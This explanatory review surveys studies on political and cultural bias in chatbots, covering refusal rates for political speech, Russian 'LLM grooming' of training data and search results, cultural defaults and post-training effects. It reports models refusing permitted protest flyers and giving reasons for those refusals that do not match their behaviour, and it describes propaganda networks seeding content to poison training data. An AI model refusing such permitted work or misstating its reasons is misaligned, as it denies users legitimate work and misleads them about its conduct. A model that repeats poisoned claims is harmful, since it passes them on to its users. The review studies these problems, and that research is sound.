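Developers train chatbots to avoid harm, and a chatbot may have learned that criticising certain governments is dangerous. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) offers some evidence of this. In March 2026 the Board, a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies, including Meta. It used only English and an internet address in Australia.

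The Board asked for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. In Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, the authorities actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The models refused 34% of the requests about the first five places and 14% of the requests about the other five.

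The language of the question cannot explain this gap, because every request was in English. Some replies mentioned laws against insulting the monarch or the risk to protesters, which suggests caution rather than approval, but the Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 said it could not make protest materials about any political leader, but it made every flyer requested about Donald Trump and King Charles. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its free press, so speech laws are not the only influence. The Board could not tell whether the refusals came from training data, developers' rules or both.

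When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments that allow criticism, so refusing to write a flyer against a government does not mean a model favours it. The language audits have a similar problem because their judges had to pick the more favourable of two answers. They would pick a vague answer in Chinese over a critical one in English even if the vague answer contained no praise. ChatGPT gave such a pair of answers about democracy in China.

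Caution could therefore explain part of the difference between languages, especially if developers have trained their models to be more careful in Chinese. It cannot explain the results of the Llama experiment, in which every version had the same English post-training. It also seems unlikely that American companies wrote rules to protect the governments of Turkmenistan and Tajikistan only in those countries' languages. Comparing base models with the chatbots made from them can separate the effects of caution and training data more directly.

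### Do speakers of different languages just disagree?

People in China may genuinely think better of their government than English speakers do. A model that reproduced this difference would not be skewed relative to the views of its Chinese users.

The Llama experiment gives this explanation some support. General Chinese web pages made the model more favourable to the government even after the researchers had removed pages that matched the state-coordinated collections. Some of that effect may come from sincere opinions, and some may come from censorship, which deletes criticism without leaving official wording that a program could detect. The experiment cannot separate the two, but scripted news had a stronger effect than the general pages, which shows that official text has an influence beyond that of ordinary Chinese writing.

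None of these studies compared the answers with a survey in which people felt free to criticise the government, and such surveys are hard to conduct in the countries where the effect is largest. Amayuelas and colleagues checked whether their pattern of neutral points followed known differences in cultural values and found no match beyond chance. That counts against a simple cultural explanation, although their topics were mostly policies rather than governments.

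English answers are not a neutral baseline, because English-language news comes largely from countries where newspapers compete for readers, and earlier research suggests that competition encourages negative coverage. A gap between languages therefore doesn't show which one is skewed. However, in building an open multilingual model, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) filtered Russian web text on certain political topics because it considered the text's viewpoint a product of laws against dissent rather than of agreement among Russians.

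### Flooding the web with propaganda

The influence that Waight and colleagues describe can occur without anyone planning it. Their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence chatbots in the past. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, may be an exception. It copies material from Russian state media and similar sources into many languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data rather than to attract readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming. PULSE-Z cites a later count of up to 23,000 articles a day from the network.

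Such articles can affect a chatbot's answers in two ways. They can enter the training data and change the model itself, which takes months, or the chatbot can find them when it searches the web, so an article published this morning can affect an answer this afternoon. A developer can block a website from the chatbot's searches, but it is much harder to remove the influence of text the model has already learned from.

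Reports often confuse training data with live search. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, said that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Russian disinformation network in 33% of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes this to training data in its headline, but it quotes a NewsGuard statement about "retrieved data", which suggests live search.

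*LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the following month and found much less repetition of false claims. Researchers asked 13 questions based on false Russian claims, repeated each one in Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 34 answers (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support the claim, and most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked to disinformation.

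Almost all the citations appeared in answers to questions about obscure details that few other websites had covered. The researchers therefore blame data voids, topics on which reliable information is scarce, rather than successful grooming. But the two explanations overlap, because a propagandist can deliberately invent a story too obscure for reliable sources to have covered. The study was also small and used only English, in which reliable reporting is probably easiest to find.

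NewsGuard's higher figure may partly reflect its choice of questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for including some answers in its count that had identified a claim as false.

Even without grooming, state media has an advantage in live search because it is usually free and open, while many Western newspapers charge readers or block AI companies' crawlers. As a result, chatbots frequently send users to state media, according to the policy institute FDD's *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026). Blocking known propaganda sites would only partly help. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that a blocklist missed most of the documents supporting Russian propaganda narratives, because many were on mainstream sites.

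There is less evidence about the training route. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, counted 37 pages from the Pravda network's English site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly crawl of two billion pages, they would make up only one page in 50,000. But the network could have written most of the available text on a story that hardly anyone else has covered.

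Filters may keep such pages out of a model's training data. To look for signs that a model had been trained on them, DFRLab gave the opening sentences of known articles to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model continued a 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. But the model could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites.

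The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so this test cannot show whether newer models have learned from them. DFRLab expects the articles to skew future answers "almost certainly", but its results do not support that much confidence. The test also did not examine whether the model presents the articles' claims as true when a user asks an ordinary question, which is different from reciting an article from its first sentence.

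The network's claims could also enter training data through more trusted websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's sites among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the notes that users of X add to misleading posts. A model learns little about an article from a link alone. But if a Wikipedia editor also repeats the article's claim, the claim becomes part of a page that quality filters are likely to keep and that a blocklist of propaganda sites would not remove.

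## Whose customs and values does a chatbot assume?

When researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange", although most pumpkins in Japan are green. When they asked specifically about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) uses this example to show that a model can have the right knowledge and not apply it.

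This is one of three ways a chatbot can fail on culture. It can also lack the knowledge, so that it gets the answer wrong even when the user names the country. Or the user may not name a country, and the chatbot defaults to the same few every time. For example, the emergency number is different in London, Sydney and Chicago, and a chatbot that always gives the American one is assuming an American user. A user can solve the pumpkin problem by adding two words, but missing knowledge can only come from more text.

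### Missing knowledge

A model that scores low on questions about a culture may lack knowledge of it, or may just have trouble with the language. To separate these problems, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models in 13 languages in *The Masked Advantage*. Some of their multiple-choice questions, mostly from regional exams, required local knowledge, and others didn't. The models answered both kinds in the local language and in English.

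The researchers used a formula from exam design that gives the probability of a correct answer as 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If a question is equally difficult in both languages, b cancels out, and the difference in θ between the languages equals the difference in the log-odds of a correct answer.

For Telugu and Nepali, the study's languages with the fewest resources, using the local language instead of English lowered the odds of a correct answer much less on local questions than on general ones. The average difference on general questions was −1.22, which means the odds were 30% of those in English. On local questions the difference was −0.27, or 76% of the odds in English. Zhang and colleagues treat the gap between the two figures, 0.95, as the advantage of the local language for reaching local knowledge. They found such an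 advantage in 98% of the model-language combinations in their main results.

Some of this advantage may come from the translations. A question about a village festival could become harder in English because the festival's name is unfamiliar in English spelling. The method assumes that translation doesn't make local questions harder in this way. Still, the results suggest that many poor answers in Telugu are due to the models' weak command of the language. The four commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had some of the smallest language handicaps and usually did better on local questions in the local language than in English.

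Smaller models have gaps in their knowledge. Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, asked three models with 7 or 8 billion weights about everyday life in 14 countries and regions. The wrong options were correct answers for other places, which made guessing harder. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right answer from four options 43% of the time overall, and 39% of the time for the least documented places, such as Assam and Ethiopia.

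### Knowledge that stays unused

To measure how often models fail to use information they have learned, Veselovsky and colleagues gave seven models pairs of options, one American and one local. One question was whether George or Sergey was a common name "here". They compared each model's accuracy in English after the statement "I live in Russia" with its accuracy in Russian without that statement, and did the same for Turkish, French and Bengali.

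Accuracy was usually more than 10 percentage points higher when the prompt named the country. The largest gap was 68 points, for a small multilingual model in Bengali. Bigger models had smaller gaps, with an average of 37 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 20 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

This comparison changes the language as well as the hint, so the models' weak Bengali could explain part of the largest gap. Another of the team's tests avoids this problem by keeping the question in the local language and adding one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency. The gap shrank greatly in that test, so the models must already have had much of the knowledge.

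Naming the user's country has drawbacks. In one experiment, models wrote 24 short stories 30 times each, with and without a statement of where the user lived. With the statement, the stories resembled each other more, and a model used as a judge rated them more stereotyped. The increase in similarity was small for GPT-4o, from 0.317 to 0.324 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

Models can also fail to respond to much stronger hints than the language of the question. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) uses social media posts in nine Asian languages, each with a name, dish or place removed. One Korean post says the writer absolutely has to try [blank] on a trip to Korea. The researchers filled each gap with Asian and Western items in turn and recorded which the model rated more probable. Their score is the percentage of pairs in which the Western item was rated more probable,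 so 50% means no preference.

The four models, from the Llama, Qwen, Aya and Gemma families, mostly scored between 30% and 40% on posts where only a local item made sense. They favoured local items overall, but much less than a person would. Their scores were only slightly higher on posts where either kind of item would fit, so context that called for a local item made little difference.

The score probably overstates the problem, because it depends on how common each item is as well as where it comes from. A model may assign "pizza" a higher probability than an obscure Korean drink in almost any sentence. The models also did not favour Western items in every test. They were often more accurate with Asian items when they had to find an item in a longer passage, and Llama and Gemma tended to read sentences as more negative when they contained Western items.

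### Value surveys

The earliest large comparisons looked at opinions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 Pew survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, using the formula

agreement = 1 − W/(N − 1)

N is the number of options, and W is the smallest average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the public's. If a question has four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", and the whole public chooses the first, a model that always chooses the second scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, and one that always chooses the last scores 0.

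On most topics, the nine models disagreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans disagree on climate change. All nine poorly reflected the views of people aged 65 or over, widowed people and Mormons. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries. It used 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as family, religion and politics. The one model tested, from Anthropic, gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not bring its answers closer to those of Russians.

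When asked how a Russian would answer, the model changed its answers, but the new answers partly reflected a stereotype of Russians. On sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. Among Russians surveyed, about 31% had chosen "morally unacceptable" and 42% "morally acceptable".

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on a well-known map of countries' values. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values. A country's position depends on its people's answers to ten questions on topics such as trust, God and abortion. All five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved the newer models closer to its people's values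 for 71–81% of countries and territories.

### Do the survey results hold for newer models?

Several studies have also found the Western lean. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave a different questionnaire to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and found that most were closest to the United States when the prompt named no culture. The models had trouble imitating Japan and China, although two were from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Tao and colleagues' findings also apply to open models.

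The exact position of any one model is much less certain. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map study with 12 models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project. They could not place two of the models, which refused some questions, such as those on homosexuality and abortion. The other ten were all in the self-expression half of the map, but that is a broad region, and two small Chinese models were so far towards the secular end that they were outside the range of the researchers' chart.

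Nguyen and Ahmad then asked the same questions in friendly, neutral and combative tones. The change of tone moved one model, Mistral 7B, by 2.41 units, which is comparable to the distance between real countries. For each model and question, they also calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). In those cases, one round of questions cannot reliably distinguish a model from the others. But the ratio is weak evidence about whether the models lean toward the same culture. If all 12 had identical Western values, there would be no variation between them and the ratio would be very large. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust rankings of models by culture, but weaker reason to doubt their shared lean.

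### Which country does a model choose?

Chatbots need to choose an example, such as a typical breakfast or a famous legend, more often than they need to answer survey questions about values. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, studied these choices with a set of questions called CROQ. It has 20 questions on each of 66 subjects, from manners to trade, in 24 languages, for a total of 31,680. None of them names a place. A typical prompt is a question about what values shape family life "in region/place", followed by an instruction to be brief and choose the place.

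Eight models answered every question, and GPT-4o mini identified the countries in their answers. In a manual check of 264 answers in four languages, it was right 98% of the time. In the table, "home" means a country where the language of the question is official. The counts for Japan and the United States leave out home answers, and the last two columns are averages over the 24 languages.

| Model | Home | Japan | United States | Countries named (diversity) | Evenness (entropy) |
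|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 | 82 | 0.40 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 | 88 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 | 79 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 | 116 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 | 102 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 | 95 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 | 113 | 0.50 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 | 120 | 0.59 |

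Models usually chose a home country. When they chose a foreign one, Japan led in five models and the United States in two, with a tie in Gemini. India, China and France were far behind. The ranking also varied by subject, with the United States first for geography and the economy, and Japan down to third or fourth for politics and history.

Japan's overall lead over the United States, 13,261 mentions to 9,518, is partly due to how mentions were counted. Answers to English questions count towards Japan's total but not the United States', because it is a home country for English. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, the totals are 10,368 and 8,782, so the lead falls from 39% to 18%. But Japan leads even in English, where the models mentioned it 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times.

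Nobody has explained this convincingly. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that base models spread their English answers more evenly across countries, which suggests post-training has a role. The prompt may matter as well. An instruction to choose a place might push a model toward an interesting example, and writers often use Japan as one when they discuss customs.

### Why answers in smaller languages stay close to home

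The study's diversity score is the number of different countries a model names. Its entropy score measures how evenly the answers are spread over them, where 0 means that every answer names the same country and 1 means that all countries are equally common. The usual formula is

entropy = −Σ p ln(p) / ln(K)

where p is each country's share of the answers and K is the number of countries. If four countries get 25% each, the entropy is 1. If one gets 85% and the others get 5% each, it is 0.42, although the diversity is four in both cases.

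| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Home | Diversity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.8% | 31% | 157 | 0.69 |
| Russian | 6.1% | 36% | 146 | 0.60 |
| Japanese | 5.2% | 59% | 114 | 0.36 |
| Hindi | 0.19% | 70% | 56 | 0.14 |
| Amharic | 0.003% | 77% | 38 | 0.13 |

Across all 24 languages, the rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and its diversity score was 0.84. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues suggest that models fall back on safe answers in languages with little text. A more specific possible explanation, based on the mixture formula, is that some languages indicate a country more strongly than others. English pages discuss every country, so a question in English is a poor clue to which country it concerns. Amharic is spoken mainly in Ethiopia, and if most of its few web pages are about Ethiopia, a question in Amharic points strongly to that country.

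Users often want local answers, so a low diversity score isn't necessarily a fault. It also doesn't show that a model is knowledgeable, because the researchers recorded only which country each answer named, not whether the answer was true. In Hausa, the models named no identifiable place 31% of the time.

### A lean towards American facts

Few users tell a chatbot to pick a place, as CROQ does. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) used ordinary questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the legal drinking age?" and "Who was the first president?" Their test, LocQA, has 44 questions in 12 languages, with answers for 49 countries or regions. They gave it to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

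Sometimes the American answer is also the local one. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too, so a model that says 21 in Indonesian may be right about Indonesia. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of American answers that would be correct locally:

US bias = observed share of replies with the American answer − expected share

In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies, compared with an expected 26%. The difference, 0.24, is the average bias. Bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, to 0.42 for Grok 4.

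Most replies that leaned American did not replace local facts. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one, as when it answered a Korean question about dialling codes with the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In another 8.7%, it picked the American answer from several that were valid for the language, such as 911 for an emergency in Spanish, which works in Mexico but not in Spain. Only 6.5% of replies replaced the local answer completely, as when one model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the American one.

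The score counts a reply if the American answer appears anywhere in it, so models that list many countries get higher scores. This largely explains why chatbots scored higher than the base models they came from, since the increase in US bias correlated at 0.95 with the increase in the number of answers per reply. But longer lists cannot explain the replies that contain only the American answer. Calculating the same score for Britain or China would show how much of the bias is specific to the United States.

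Japan's prominence in CROQ is compatible with the American lean in LocQA, because a chatbot can draw its examples from one country while assuming facts about another. A travel writer might likewise use Kyoto to illustrate temple etiquette and still give prices in dollars.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared countries that share a language. They divided each country's share of the models' answers by its expected share, so a score of 1 is neutral. In French, models favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. In Spanish, they favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. A country with ten times as many speakers scored about 0.19 higher, but population explained only 41% of the variation in scores.

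Naming the country fixed most errors. Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their remaining errors.

### How models store cultures

A model's answers show its assumptions but not how it arrived at them. Yu and colleagues developed a method called CultureScope to examine the model's internal computation. In one example, they asked a model where Greeks like to go on holiday, and it answered "Zakynthos". They copied the internal numbers it had computed for this answer into a second prompt, which made the model list related items. The list included Santorini and Crete, but also Istanbul.

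To measure how much two cultures overlap, the researchers first calculated how distinctive each item is for a culture:

distinctiveness = (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The expected count is how often an item would appear if it were equally common in every culture's list. An item that appears less often than expected scores zero. Suppose an item appears 30 times among 1,000 items listed for China, and 40 times among 14,000 items for all cultures. Its expected count for China is 1,000 × 40/14,000, or about 2.9, so its distinctiveness is about 258. If the item is also distinctive for South Korea, those 258 points count towards the overlap from China to South Korea.

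In Llama 3.1, the overlap was large from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan, so the model partly merges neighbouring cultures. The overlap was small for Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia when the researchers looked at what was distinctive about them. Yu and colleagues do not treat this as good news, because the model listed few items for these places. A model with almost no information about a culture has little to confuse with another, so its bias score can be low for that reason alone.

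The researchers also report a "Western-dominance bias", but their evidence for it is weaker. When Llama 3.1 could choose a wrong answer from a well-documented culture, it did so 19% of the time, compared with 18% for each of the other wrong answers. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. The well-documented group also included China, Iran and Algeria, so the test shows a slight preference for cultures with more text rather than for the West.

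Models do capture some differences between cultures, though. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared 43 countries and tested whether models represent two countries more similarly when people there gave more similar answers to the World Values Survey. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, while physical distance between the countries had a correlation of 0.25 with the survey.

### Why speaking many languages is not knowing many cultures

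A model can learn grammar and vocabulary from any text in a language, but it learns a community's customs only from text that describes them or takes them for granted. A Hindi translation of an American cookbook can teach a model good Hindi, but the cooking it teaches is American. A news report on the US Congress, even one originally written in Bengali, teaches it nothing about politics in Bangladesh.

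The mixture formula shows how translated text could change an answer. Suppose 60% of the text about brides in some language is translated from English. The translations mention a white dress 90% of the time, while local writers mention one only 10% of the time. The probability of "white" is then 58%, which makes it the most likely answer even though local writers rarely mention it.

None of these studies measured how much of the text is translated, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. When Naous and colleagues searched web text for names, food and drinks, they found many of the same Western items in Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Some of that text is probably translated, and some comes from local people writing about Western foods such as lasagne.

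How models process languages may add to the problem. According to research summarised in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025), models convert text in different languages into a shared internal form that is often biased towards English. This lets a model apply what it learned in English when answering in Korean, which helps with chemistry but can also bring in American assumptions about tax years and tipping.

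People who share a language may also have different cultures. French is official in 29 countries, so even a model trained only on text originally written in French could reflect the customs of Paris or those of Kinshasa, and more of the text probably comes from Paris.

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also come closer to the values of its speakers. It compared models from Google's Gemma family and from OpenAI with the World Values Survey. As the models got better at Portuguese, their answers moved closer to those of Portuguese speakers, but the pattern was inconsistent in other languages.

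## Is the bias learned in pretraining or added afterwards?

Web text and post-training are both possible sources of the American assumptions and national leanings in chatbots' answers. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, and far fewer people write, choose or rate the examples. Researchers disagree about which stage matters more, and the answer affects what a developer should do. Recruiting different raters costs much less than assembling a different corpus, but it may achieve little if the base model is already skewed.

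### The volunteers of OpenAssistant

Most post-training data comes with no information about the people who made it. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, is an exception. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings. The volunteers wrote questions, answered them as if they were the chatbot, and ranked each other's answers.

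The organisers surveyed contributors through the project's chat server, and 270 people replied, or about 2% of the volunteers. 89.1% of the annotators identified as male, and the median age was 26. Their motives and levels of education varied widely, and 111 of the 270 were contributing to a community project for the first time. The survey reached only people who were active on the server, so it may not describe the other volunteers. But active people also influenced the data most, because a small number of heavy users wrote much of it.

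The mix of languages also reflects who heard about the project. English and Spanish dominate the dataset. The project began among English-speaking programmers, and well-known figures in the Spanish machine learning community publicised it.

To limit the influence of volunteers' opinions, the project's guidelines required them not to rank answers by personal belief, and to mention at least two common viewpoints when a user asked the chatbot for an opinion. However, ranking favours the majority even when everyone follows the rules. Three people usually ranked each set of answers, and a program merged their rankings into one. If two volunteers prefer answer A to answer B and the third prefers B, the merged ranking puts A first and doesn't record the disagreement. If 89.1% of the rankers are men, a random panel of three has a male majority 97% of the time. That majority affects the ranking only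 where men and women would rank the answers differently, which the survey didn't measure.

Kilcher and colleagues also gave political questionnaires to a model trained on the conversations. They found its leanings "more balanced and varied" than ChatGPT's, but they used only some of the available tests and call the results very preliminary. They compared the model with ChatGPT rather than with the same model before fine-tuning, so the effect of the volunteers' text cannot be determined from this comparison.

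### From human answers to model answers

Companies have relied on much smaller groups. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then trained InstructGPT to earn higher scores.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) gives the demographics of the people who judged an early DeepMind chatbot. All of them lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language. Women made up 54%, white people 81%, and people aged 65 or over only 3%. The ethnic mix was close to Britain's, but the group was very unusual by world standards.

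Models now do much of this work, at least in open projects. OpenAssistant banned volunteers who pasted in answers from ChatGPT, and only 8,576 of its messages (5%) were openly machine-written. By contrast, other models wrote most of the example answers for Olmo 3 and supplied most of its comparisons. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) notes that widely used preference datasets often consist of model-generated answers scored by another model. Comparable figures for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not public. Bladon and Bent note that developers disclose too little for outsiders to separate the effects of fine-tuning, human feedback and safety training.

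Replacing people with models doesn't remove the influence of communities, because a model can pass on its opinions through examples that contain none. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this using pairs of "teacher" models with opposite leanings, for example one closer to Democrats and one closer to Republicans. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a test of mathematics, common sense or general knowledge. The researchers then trained smaller models on these answers and asked them survey questions.

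The smaller models tended to lean the same way as their teachers. The average difference was in the expected direction on all three tests, for all three smaller models, and for opinions that divide people by party, education or religion. The researchers had deliberately given the teachers clear leanings, so an ordinary teacher might have a weaker effect. Still, a model trained on mathematics solutions written by another company's chatbot may also pick up some of the preferences of the people who trained that chatbot.

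### Seven base models and their chatbots

If geopolitical bias comes from pretraining, a base model should already have it. Bladon and Bent tested this on seven base models and the chatbots their developers made from them. Three of the base models came from Western companies (Meta, Google and the French company Mistral) and four from Chinese ones. The models judged conflicts among eight countries, which make 28 possible pairs.

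The design removes two things that could look like a national preference. Each type of conflict had one version in which the first country was the aggressor and another in which it was the defender, so a model that always sides with defenders doesn't appear to favour any country. The researchers also reversed the order of the countries, so that a preference for the first option cancels out on average. For example, if a model leans towards the first option by 1 in log-odds and towards China by 0.5, its score for China is +1.5 when China comes first and −0.5 when China comes second. The average, +0.5, is the real preference.

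The main analysis included only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the preferred country switched between the "more justifiably" and "less justifiably" questions in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language. The effects were in the same direction with a 50% cutoff, which kept 75 scenarios, and the main result was slightly stronger with a 90% cutoff, which kept 18.

The table shows how strongly the four Chinese models favoured China in English, in log-odds.

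| Model | Developer | Base model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen's change is equivalent to going from a 46% to a 95% chance of answering in China's favour. It was the only one of the four Chinese models to end up clearly on China's side. GLM and Baichuan also moved towards China but finished close to neutral, and Yi moved slightly the other way. All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. So post-training shifted the answers towards what Bladon and Bent treat as the maker's side in six of the seven families.

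Qwen's result held up well in further checks. The researchers had originally given only the chatbots an introductory sentence acknowledging that both sides had valid perspectives, but using the same prompt for chatbots and base models barely changed the difference between them. The result also had the same direction with three other wordings of the question. Telling the Qwen chatbot to answer as neutrally as possible cut its preference for China from +3.09 to +1.37.

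### Do the shifts follow the maker's nationality?

The evidence for a general pattern is much weaker than the evidence for Qwen. If each family were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time (the study's binomial p = 0.125). Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05.

Bladon and Bent also ran a test that accounts for the size of each shift, which gave a p-value of 0.032. However, this result depends on two model families with doubtful measurements. GLM's base model had unusually strong preferences between countries, and the researchers suspect that its training data already included instructions. Mistral's base model hardly ever answered with A or B. The p-value rises to about 0.07 without GLM, and to about 0.17 without GLM and Mistral.

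The idea of a "maker's side" is also questionable for the Western models, because the test counts any move against China as a move towards the maker. In English, the French company's chatbot disfavoured France too (−1.46). It favoured France only when the researchers asked in French (+0.45). The Western chatbots were also more negative about China when its opponent was Indonesia, Canada or Australia than when it was the United States. One would expect the opposite if American companies had trained their models to favour America. The results fit better with Western chatbots becoming less favourable to China for some other reason, such as training examples that criticise authoritarian governments or military threats.

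For one model family, Yi, even the direction of the shift depended on a detail of the scoring. Yi's chatbot often begins its answer with an opening bracket, so its first token is not a letter. Yi seemed to move towards China when the researchers ignored this, but it moved away when they supplied the bracket and measured the next token.

All the models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently. The scenarios also left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects that Chinese developers probably control most, so the result for Qwen could understate how much post-training affects answers on those subjects.

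A base model may also score near zero because this format doesn't bring out its preference. Qwen's base model gave almost all its probability to A or B, so it had learned how to fill in such an answer, but it may not have chosen the letter by judging the conflict. The same model might favour China when continuing a newspaper article, a task much closer to its pretraining. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they cannot tell whether post-training creates a preference or makes an existing one measurable, although they think Qwen's results suggest that it creates one.

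The preference also changed when the chatbots could write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing. Qwen's fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices were almost evenly split, because it tended to pick option B whichever country that was. The preference of Gemma, made by Google, went from −1.01 to −4.65. Six of the seven chatbots still leaned in the same direction, so the test usually shows the direction of a preference but is a poor guide to its size in ordinary use.

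### Post-training is also data

Even if the shift happens entirely in post-training, the study's title, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, draws a false contrast, because post-training also learns from data. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of next-token prediction as pretraining to example conversations, and preference optimisation learns from a dataset of comparisons. People wrote or selected all of this text, directly or through other models, just as they wrote the web.

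Post-training data can also be more politically lopsided than the web. Ceron and colleagues found 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, compared with 1.8 in its pretraining corpus.

Bladon and Bent compared models before and after post-training, but did not examine who wrote or rated the training data. Their results are evidence about when a preference becomes measurable, but they don't show whether staff, contractors, volunteers or another chatbot caused it. Bladon and Bent also say they cannot distinguish a deliberate national preference from a side effect of training for helpfulness or caution.

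### Following opinions through post-training

Comparing a model only before and after post-training cannot show which step changes its opinions, so Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at intermediate points. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

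They fine-tuned the same base models on two popular datasets. WildChat is a log of people's conversations with ChatGPT, with answers mostly from GPT-3.5, and Alpaca is a set of machine-written tasks and answers. The table shows the effect on a small Llama model's answers about immigration.

| Fine-tuned on | Most common stance in the dataset | Change in share of neutral answers | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
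| WildChat | Neutral (72.3%) | +38 points | More neutral answers |
| Alpaca | Supportive (67%) | +1 point | Supportive answers rose by 15 points |

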